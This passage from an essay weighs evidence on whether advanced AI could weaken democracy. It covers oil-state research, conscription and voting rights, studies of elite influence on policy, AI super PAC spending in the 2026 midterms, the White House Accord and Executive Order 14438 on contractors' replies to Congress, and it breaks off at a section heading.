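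Competition drives each step. A ministry that keeps human officials may be slower than a rival state's ministry, and a company that insists on close human oversight may lose its market. Elections could continue throughout, and politicians would still take the formal decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. This differs from Drago and Laine's scenario, in which a small group of people escapes accountability, because here the politicians whom voters hold to account may not be in control.

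If people lose their wages to AI, the obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI and give them an income. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that this would give the government economic leverage over its citizens, because they would depend on its payments instead of funding it through their taxes. Whether this dependence would be worse than poverty is a separate question, and most people would presumably take the income.

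This argument has two main weaknesses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume, sometimes implicitly, uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and his co-authors concede that the implicit influence of citizens is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it, which also makes it hard to test. Oil states are the closest available substitute because their governments have needed their citizens' taxes less than other governments have.

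### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to estimate how a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, affected its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, the size of the Muslim population, membership of the OECD (a group of rich countries), and the country's previous democracy score. Oil had a clear negative effect. A state as dependent on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points from oil alone. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the idea that a government's dependence on its citizens supports democracy, because farming needs many workers and the money goes mainly to private hands.

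Ross also tested why oil has this effect. When he added a measure of how far the government relied on taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. The effect of taxes disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead. Military spending accounted for about 6% of oil's effect, and he found no sign that oil led to more soldiers. So the loss of taxpayers' leverage, which is central to the intelligence curse, seems to explain only a modest part of oil's effect.

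A more serious problem is that oil was no longer statistically significant when Ross compared each country only with itself over time, a method called fixed effects. The article reports this in a footnote. Haber and Menaldo (2011) built their critique on this point in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. A country may have had weak institutions long before it produced any oil, and those institutions could explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. They tracked 53 resource-reliant countries over time, using data going back to 1800. Democracy appeared to decline as resource wealth grew in only eight of these countries. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

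In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found no strong evidence of a curse before the 1970s. After 1980, however, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they looked at oil states without a comparison group. Many oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but the rest of the world did so faster.

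Andersen and Ross attribute the change to nationalisation. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from developing countries' oil. They cite an estimate that the host governments' share rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. They admit that they cannot prove the connection, and they calculate that oil income explains only about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within the authoritarian producers it affects.

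If they are right, it matters a lot who collects the profits from AI. A state that owned the leading AI companies, or taxed them heavily enough to fund itself from the proceeds, would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. If the companies kept the profits, the state would be less financially independent of its voters, though it might come to depend on the companies instead.

Oil makes an autocracy less likely to become democratic, but on average it has no effect on existing democracies. Andersen and Ross mention this only in passing, though it is the most important result for a country that is already democratic. Ross's first study also found no discernible damage to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. In his model, a new oil field worth 10 billion dollars a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income is 800 dollars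 a head, but by only 0.16 points if its income is 8,000 dollars.

Other critics go further. Treisman (2010) concludes in *Oil and Democracy in Russia* that even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect in countries with an established oil industry. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning showing that the oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic than their neighbours.

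### Norway, Oman and what oil cannot test

Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. Its public oil fund holds more than 1.7 trillion dollars, over 300,000 dollars per inhabitant, and the country remains a stable democracy. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts the example but doubts that many countries could copy it, since Norway had a working democracy, an honest bureaucracy and an active press before it found oil. This is a fair warning to weak democracies but mildly reassuring for strong ones, which would also have their institutions in place before the new revenue arrived.

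Norway also weakens the case for one of Drago and Laine's proposed warning signs. They suggest that the curse is taking hold when a state's revenue begins to look like that of Norway (about 30% from oil), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining) or Saudi Arabia (75%). For comparison, the average OECD country got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes in 2022. Norway and Congo get nearly the same share of their revenue from these resources but are governed very differently, so the share that comes from AI will be of little use as a warning sign unless one also knows who controls the spending.

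Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person from resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both the same ruler had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. (Irwin and colleagues write that most Omanis live in abject poverty, which is difficult to reconcile with these figures.) Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on for this comparison, explain such differences by the threats rulers perceive, arguing that those who fear revolt spend on welfare. Such spending is a concession like the one Acemoglu and Robinson describe, but it doesn't include the vote, so Omanis have no way to insist on it. Drago and Laine add that a ruler with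 AI surveillance would have less reason to fear revolt.

Oil is also an incomplete test because no oil state has been able to do without its people's work, taxes and military service all at once. Norway gets some 70% of its revenue from other sources, and its government still needs teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors. Even Saudi Arabia employs human police. Researchers therefore cannot learn from oil states what would happen to a democracy that could do without all three.

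### Soldiers and the vote

Military service offers a better historical test, because the need for it has already risen and fallen. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 to study whether technology or politics determined the size of armies. They found that railways made it possible to move and supply mass armies in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made such armies less desirable in the late twentieth. The French Revolution, which many historians regard as the origin of the mass army, made little difference to the level of mobilisation.

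These results concern the size of armies, so von Knebel cites several other studies to link armies to voting rights. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that a government asking people to risk their lives had to offer something it could not easily take back, such as the vote. However, mass armies have not always brought political rights. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union conscripted millions of men who could not vote their governments out.

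The period when states came to need fewer soldiers is a better guide to the effects of AI than the period when they needed more. In 1971 the United States lowered its voting age to 18, after campaigners argued that men old enough to be sent to Vietnam were old enough to vote. The draft ended two years later, but half a century on, 18-year-olds still have the right they gained because the state needed them as soldiers. Britain had already ended conscription, and other democracies did so later, without narrowing the electorate.

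This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which rights disappear as soon as the reason for them does. It is weaker evidence against the full version, because democracies lost only one form of dependence on their citizens. The young men the army no longer needed went to work and paid taxes, and the smaller professional armies still consisted of citizens.

### Influence without work

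Pensioners today, for example, have influence without economic leverage. Most do no paid work, so they can't strike, and armies don't conscript them. Yet governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut their pensions. Older people vote in large numbers, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) argues that Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people politically active by giving them an income, free time and a benefit to defend.

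If the same happened to people who lived on payments funded by AI, they would be a formidable voting bloc. Kulveit and his co-authors expect nearly the opposite from state support. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether elections would continue to decide who governs. Pensioners can rely on their votes partly because a government that cancelled an election would face resistance from everyone else, including people whose work it needs. They also have working children, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. Their influence shows that votes can protect people without economic leverage while others still have it, but not whether votes would still protect people if nearly everyone lost that leverage together.

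However, neither argument includes much detail about how an established democracy would stop counting votes. Easier repression gives a would-be autocrat an opportunity, but someone would still have to choose to use it, and most politicians in a working democracy have reasons to prefer the existing rules, including the chance to return to office after losing an election.

Automation may also take a long time. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, however fast the models improve. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to move into jobs directing and checking AI systems, which would preserve some dependence on human work.

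Slow automation would give voters and legislatures time to respond while they still had leverage. But the scenario Kulveit and his co-authors describe needs no sudden jump in capability, and a slow loss may be harder to organise against than a fast one. The pace could also vary by sector. Police and intelligence agencies could adopt AI for surveillance years before employers replaced most of their workers. The government would then need few people to watch its opponents, but it would still depend on taxes from wages, and a general strike could still hurt it. If employers automated first, strikes would lose their power while the police and the army still consisted of people's relatives and neighbours.

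## Whether governments follow the public or the elite

Citizens' economic leverage matters only if it leads governments to do what citizens want. Many people doubt that it does, even now, and would rather the public controlled advanced AI than a wealthy elite did. Their argument depends on three claims: that elites get their way when they disagree with the public, that the two disagree about AI, and that AI would be safer if the public got its way. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

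### What Gilens and Page measured

The best-known evidence that American elites get their way is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and his team had collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. They then checked whether the government made each change within four years. It did in 588 cases, about a third.

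Surveys usually record income in broad bands, so Gilens fitted a curve to the answers to estimate support at specific income percentiles. The 50th percentile stood for average citizens and the 90th for economic elites. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Gilens and Page estimated how strongly each set of preferences predicted a change in policy, first separately and then together.

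| Whose preferences | Coefficient when considered alone | Coefficient when all three are included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences predict policy fairly well when considered alone. When the model also includes elites and interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens falls almost to zero, and Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". The affluent seemed to have a great deal of influence. Gilens and Page estimated that a policy change had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favoured it, and a 45% chance when four in five did.

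Even with near-zero influence, average citizens may get much of what they want because the affluent want it too, a situation known as "democracy by coincidence". The affluent in this finding are people at the 90th income percentile, not billionaires. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) points out that a family at that percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn between them. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so most of what decides whether a policy passes lies outside it.

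### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree

In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) reexamined the same data and found 185 policies on which a majority of middle-income Americans disagreed with a majority of the rich. The middle got the outcome they preferred in 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) report nearly the same result in *When Do the Rich Win?* They found that the rich and the middle agreed on about 90% of policies, and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements. Over 185 policies, that is about 98 wins for the rich and 87 for the middle. The policies that the rich won did not lean consistently to the left or the right, according to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on campaign spending.

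These figures are hard to reconcile with the popular version of the finding, in which the elite almost always wins. They are less damaging to Gilens and Page's own claim, because a group can win without having any influence. Most proposed changes fail no matter who supports them, so people who oppose change usually get what they want. In the 185 disagreements, middle-income Americans were more often the side that opposed change.

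In a separate critique of the finding, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Peter Enns argued that even where the middle and the affluent differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns noted in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. He calculated that if the middle had done as well as the affluent on those policies, about 20 outcomes would have been different over more than two decades, or 1.1% of the total.

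Twenty outcomes is a small number, but counting outcomes gives a war the same weight as a minor tax credit. Gilens's title also names a weakness in Enns's reassurance. If average citizens get the policies they want mainly because the affluent agree with them, they will do badly on any issue where the two groups disagree. AI could be one, particularly if it moves income from wages to the owners of capital.

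### Why the data cannot show who has influence

The statistical problem is that people at different incomes want much the same things. Support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlates at 0.94 across the 1,779 policies. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey error and adjusted the correlation to 0.78, which is still high.

Bashir tested what such a correlation does to the estimates. He generated artificial data in which he set the true influence of average citizens, then checked whether a similar method recovered it. When he set their coefficient at about 0.4, more than half that of the elites, the method estimated it at essentially zero in over 20% of trials. These extreme errors disappeared when he made the two groups' preferences less similar.

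Gilens also used a simpler approach, looking only at policies where support among two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns's 2026 article shows how this can mislead. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
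| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In an example with four policies, the affluent support A and B more than the poor do, and the chance of adoption rises from 30% to 40% as support among the poor rises. The poor support C and D more than the affluent do, and the chance of adoption again rises with support among the poor, from 20% to 30%. But if a researcher pools all four policies, support among the poor seems to have no effect. The chance of adoption averages 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that exists within each group disappears when the groups are combined.

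Enns finds this pattern in Gilens's data. He also shows that the same method would imply that policy ignores women, and that federal policy ignored both Democrats and independents for two decades, which is very hard to believe.

However, a government that listened only to the affluent would produce exactly the same numbers, because the chance of adoption in every row is 5% plus half of the affluent's support. A government that listened to the poor but faced some other obstacle to the policies they especially liked would also produce them. Enns found the same problem in his simulations. After he corrected for Simpson's paradox, the estimates for the poor and the affluent were all between 0.30 and 0.34, whether he had designed the artificial government to follow both groups equally, only the affluent or only the poor. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy follows.

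The data can still show whether policy follows the public as a whole, because interest groups' positions differ enough from public opinion to estimate the two relationships separately. Enns estimates a coefficient of 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups, on a different scale from Gilens and Page's. The difference between the public and business groups is not statistically significant.

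In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) wondered how much this changes, since by Enns's own account a proposal is more likely to pass when the affluent like it more than others do. Enns doubts that this is an advantage to the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Since 83% of the affluent didn't support the cut, a higher chance of its passing would hardly have been an advantage to them.

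Gelman and Enns agree that surveys of the top tenth by income cannot measure the influence of the very rich. Enns suspects that billionaires or the largest corporations sometimes get policies that nearly everyone else opposes. This elite matters most for AI, since a few people own or run the leading companies, but Gilens and Page's data are least informative about it.

The best European comparison reaches a conclusion close to theirs. In *Government of the People, by the Elite, for the Rich* (2018), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer compared German policy decisions between 1980 and 2013 with the opinions of richer and poorer Germans. Policy followed the opinions of the better-off and had no relationship, or even a negative one, with those of the poor. German parties get much of their money from the state, so private campaign donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the opinions of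 different German classes also overlap, and a misleading method gave Enns the same kind of negative result for women. He also cites research in which policy sometimes more closely matches the preferences of people with middle incomes, or even of the poorest.

### What voters want from AI policy

Exit polls, the most direct evidence from the November 2026 midterms, suggest that American voters are worried about AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI will harm society more than it will help. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice.

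Neither question covers what the government should do. Voters who fear for their jobs, object to a nearby data center or expect human extinction could all give the same answer but want different laws. Gallup asked a more precise question in the spring of 2025. About 80% of Americans surveyed said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. That poll predates the cyberattacks and the data center protests of 2026, which NDTV Profit links to a rise in public concern.

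None of these questions mentions the army or the police. The answers show that people want the state to restrain AI companies, but a state can do that without restraining itself. Someone who wants strict rules for chatbots might support or oppose police use of facial recognition.

American lawmakers have responded most where they are closest to voters. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data center construction. New York, Colorado and California have passed laws on AI, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, won seats in Congress in November. Congress has passed no comparable law. The main dispute there, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is whether a single federal system should override the state laws.

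The gap between opinion and federal law does not by itself prove that elites have blocked the public's wishes, since Congress fails to act on most things, including things the affluent want. In Gilens's data, even changes that at least 80% of the affluent supported became policy only 52% of the time. This inertia tended to help average citizens in the disagreements that Bashir counted, because they more often wanted no change. But on AI, the public wants new rules, and a company that prefers light regulation gets it for as long as Congress does nothing.

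### AI money in the midterms

But AI companies and their investors do not all want light regulation. Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over the issue in 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Prominent backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI safety advocates |
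| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

(Anthropic itself gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, but stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.)

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, in which Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, was running for the House of Representatives. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, which looked like a warning to any legislator who wanted to regulate AI, although his side had spent more.

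The network then began to lose donors. Many of OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation. In October, the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He concludes from this and from interviews with observers that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

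Leading the Future's record of 41 wins out of 48 is not very informative, because many of its candidates were running in safe seats, and most of those in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The largest loss was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Committees in or close to the network spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, depending on which committees are counted, and she lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. That fits NDTV Profit's total only if the two reports count different sets of candidates.

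Much larger sums also failed. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the elections. About $224 million of this went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But Democrats did very well everywhere that year, so it's unclear how many of these candidates lost because of AI.

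Donors can also gain influence without deciding who wins. A member of Congress in a safe seat may serve for decades, and may listen to someone who helped early on. Members don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI regulations that its donors oppose. But the industry needs far less support to block a law than its critics need to pass one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", which means that 41 senators can block a bill.

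Voters may also not know who is trying to persuade them. The AI super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The midterms therefore give limited support to the claim that elites want something different from the public. The AI elite disagreed publicly about regulation, and the side that most voters seem to prefer spent more. But both of the large networks strongly favour developing AI, and together they spent about $117 million. The Guardrails Alliance, a committee critical of the industry, appears from its reported campaigns to have spent a few million dollars at most. Many voters would prefer a much slower build-out, or none, but little organised money supported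 their position. If politicians hear mainly from donors who agree that the technology should advance quickly, they may offer voters a choice only about how to regulate it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement, as AP reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

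There is a good case for making rules by agreement with companies. AI changes faster than Congress legislates, and the president needed the consent of six companies rather than 60 senators. An agreement can start at once, cover most of the leading American developers and change when the technology does. It also creates auditors and procedures that a later law could build on. For someone who worries about misuse of AI next year, a weak agreement now may be more useful than a strong law that never passes. Joe Biden's White House also used this method in 2023, when it obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies.

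The drawback is that the companies write the rules they must follow. A company will not usually sign a promise that would seriously hurt its business, so the accord is unlikely to contain the rules on which the industry and the public disagree most. An auditor can judge the companies' conduct, but under a voluntary agreement the consequences, which Bovens considers essential to accountability, depend on the president's goodwill or displeasure. Legislators held no vote that would have shown constituents where each of them stood.

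The accord also increases the president's discretion. A president who can praise or punish a company without a statute might overlook a friend's breach and punish a critic's. A law from Congress would bind the companies more firmly, but it could also bind the government, for example by specifying when officials may demand access to a model and who must approve it.

### Would the public protect democracy?

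Giving the public its way would not necessarily make democracy safe, even if the first two claims are right and elites often get what they want at the public's expense.

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal argue that artificial general intelligence would change everybody's life, and that a few companies have no right to decide alone whether to build it. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop a technology if they choose. They think inviting public comment is not enough, because a company that asks for comments still sets the agenda, and investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will want a return. They therefore want democratic oversight and a publicly funded developer that serves only the public interest.

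Lazar and Pascal's argument establishes who has the right to decide, but it doesn't show that the decision will be safe. They expect that if an AI system governed better than people, voters and officials would be strongly tempted to let it run schools, agencies and even elections, and eventually to let it choose society's priorities. Decades of research on automation suggest to them that people who supervise a reliable machine stop supervising it properly. A democratic public could therefore give up its power voluntarily.

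In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that neither democracies nor authoritarian states can hold autonomous AI to account, because law relies on the threat of sanctions, which cannot deter software. He presents no data, and his claim seems too sweeping for today's systems, which still depend on companies that governments can regulate, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed.

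Researchers can test whether voters would defend democracy against their own leaders. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik showed a representative sample of Americans pairs of imaginary candidates and asked which they would vote for. The candidates differed in party, policies and personal background, and some had taken an undemocratic position, such as proposing to ignore court rulings by judges from the other party, prosecute journalists who refused to reveal their sources, or close polling stations in areas that supported the other side. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could measure how many votes a candidate lost because of each one.

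Graham and Svolik found that a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of the vote. The loss fell to about 3.5% when they looked only at pairs of candidates who, as in real elections, came from different parties and also disagreed on policy. Most people disliked the undemocratic position but disliked the other party more. Strong partisans and people with extreme policy views were the least willing to punish their own side.

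Respondents have nothing at stake in a hypothetical choice, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. In Montana in 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for a House seat, assaulted a reporter the evening before the vote. Many people had already voted by mail, which let Graham and Svolik compare votes cast before and after the assault. They again found the public to be a limited check, and Gianforte won.

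A penalty of 3.5% can still decide a close race, but it will not unseat a politician in a safe district. The penalty is smallest where polarization is greatest, and Haggard and Kaufman found that backsliding is also most likely to begin there. Voters in Hungary removed Viktor Orbán after sixteen years, but voters sometimes reward a leader who weakens checks, as El Salvador's did when they re-elected Nayib Bukele in 2024.

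A candidate in 2028 might promise to use AI to find illegal immigrants, tax cheats or extremists, and to ignore any judge who objected. If the experiment is a good guide, most of his party's voters would still vote for him, especially if they disliked the people he was looking for. Even if two-thirds of the electorate distrusted AI, it would make little difference, because many of them would distrust the other party more than they distrusted AI.

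Graham and Svolik also told their respondents exactly what each candidate had done. Real voters can punish only conduct they know about, and a government can classify much of what it does with AI, especially in the armed forces.

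## How military control limits what legislatures can see and stop

Voters who cannot see what a government does with a technology have to rely on legislators to monitor it. In most policy areas, a committee can question officials in public, read the contracts, cut the budget or change the law. All of this is harder when the armed forces control the technology. Secrecy limits how many legislators know about it, and the president can give orders without a vote. Very large defence requests can bypass the annual budget review, and a military operation may be over before a committee meets. Nuclear weapons have raised all these problems since the 1940s, and Congress's experience with them is the best available guide to how much oversight it could lose or keep over military AI.

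### What Congress knew about the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. The War Department paid for the early work from broad accounts for engineering and war production, but by 1944 the project needed too much money to hide. That February, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, explained the project to three leaders of the House of Representatives, and four senators heard about it in June. They arranged for their colleagues to approve the money without asking what it was for. Five more House members visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge in May 1945. Only about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress had an official explanation before the United States used the bomb.

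Harry Truman was not among the few members of Congress briefed on the Manhattan Project. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, and in 1943 he asked about a huge plant being built in Washington state to make plutonium for the project. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman received a full briefing only in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

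Congress now has much better access to secrets than it once did. The House and Senate have had permanent intelligence committees since the 1970s, and the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. But the president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and a member who receives a secret briefing usually can't discuss it with voters, most colleagues or outside experts. As a result, the few members who knew about the secret wiretapping after 2001 could do little about it.

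AI may be easier to hide than the atomic bomb was. Senator Truman could see that someone was building an enormous plant. But an official can give a model already running on a classified network a new task, such as choosing targets in another country or searching Americans' records, by changing its instructions. This needs no new building and perhaps no new money, so a legislator may have no reason to ask about it.

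### A committee that could oversee secret technology

After the Second World War, Congress moved the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission and set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members could learn of secrets they would not have known to ask about. The committee had its own staff with security clearances. It could also write legislation, which joint committees normally cannot do, and it later gained control over the commission's authorised spending.

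Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes what such a committee could achieve. In late 1960, some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. At a base in West Germany, they found German-piloted planes loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. Agnew and the committee pressed for coded locks that would stop anyone from using the bombs without permission. Some officers objected that the locks could fail or cause delays in a war, but in 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

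Legislators with clearances, technical help and the right to visit thus found a danger that the armed forces had tolerated, and helped fix it without publishing any secrets. This is strong evidence against the claim that a legislature cannot oversee a secret technology.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is evidence that Congress can stay well informed about a secret military technology, but weaker evidence that oversight will restrain the technology's use. The committee strongly supported the hydrogen bomb and nuclear power, and critics came to see it as a partner of the Atomic Energy Commission, which it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A similar committee for military AI could be just as well informed and still mostly push for more drones.

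### Executive Order 14438

Private companies know much of what Congress would want to learn about military AI. They build the models, may keep records of how the models perform, and correspond with officials about how the models may be used. On 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, President Trump signed an order that affects how these companies can answer legislators.

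Executive Order 14438 requires all federal contractors and subcontractors to immediately notify the White House and the agency they work for of any request from Congress about their work for, or communications with, the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's qualified right to keep some deliberations confidential. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) notes that the duty to notify applies whether or not the request seeks privileged material. Agencies are to consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply, or barring those companies from future work.

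The administration says the order is needed so that officials can share sensitive information with contractors without fear that it will reach "unauthorized third parties", a term that in the order includes members of Congress. The order's text, as quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, warns that otherwise officials will share less, contractors will become less efficient, and the government may have to stop using them for some purposes. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as protection from "congressional overreach".

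There is a reasonable argument for withholding the executive's confidential messages to contractors from legislative committees. US presidents of both parties have claimed executive privilege, and the Supreme Court accepts a limited form of it. Because the government contracts out so much of its work, the privilege would protect very little if a committee could get a confidential message from the company that received it. A legislator could also leak a military plan for political reasons.

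But the order makes companies report every request, which is more than it needs to protect privileged messages. Early notice lets the White House learn what a committee is investigating and prepare before the committee has seen anything. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* points out that the order also has no definitions and no procedure for reviewing a claim of privilege. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional". Courts have not settled the question. National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* predicts challenges over whether procurement law gives the president this power, over Congress's right to issue subpoenas, and over contractors' freedom of speech.

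The table applies the order's wording to requests a committee might send to an AI company. The last column is an inference because the budget office has not yet explained how agencies should apply the order.

| What the committee asks for | Must the company notify the White House? | Could the White House tell it to withhold the material? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with the Pentagon about using a model to choose targets | Yes | Yes, if officials consider them privileged |
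| The company's own tests of a model it supplies to the Pentagon | Yes | Unclear, because the power to withhold covers communications |
| Safety information about a model it sells only to the public | Probably not | Probably not |

The order's legal force may matter less than how quickly the executive branch and Congress can each penalize a company. An agency can cancel a contract quickly. Congress can issue a subpoena and hold a company in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to prosecute a company for obeying the president. Congress can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. After the House sued Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in 2019, it needed almost two years to get his testimony. An AI supplier that depends on government work therefore has good reason to follow the White House's instructions while the legal dispute continues.

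Companies also have reasons to cooperate with Congress. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) warns that withholding information from Congress could expose them to charges of contempt or obstruction. From January 2027, Democrats will also write the defence bills that fund these companies. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony and an examination of contracts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A company that expects to sell AI to several administrations may not want a reputation for obstructing the committee that authorises the purchases. A company already in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic has been in court, may welcome a subpoena.

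Legislators could also hear directly from employees. The order doesn't change the laws that protect contractors' staff who tell members of Congress about abuse, gross waste or danger, but those laws don't apply to the intelligence agencies, where some of the most sensitive uses of AI are likely to be.

Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that the order took effect at once, but agencies must still impose its duties on companies, probably through new contract clauses. The budget office has no deadline for issuing its guidance. The order's effect on AI oversight will become clearer when the new committees send their first requests.

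### The Super Intelligence Force

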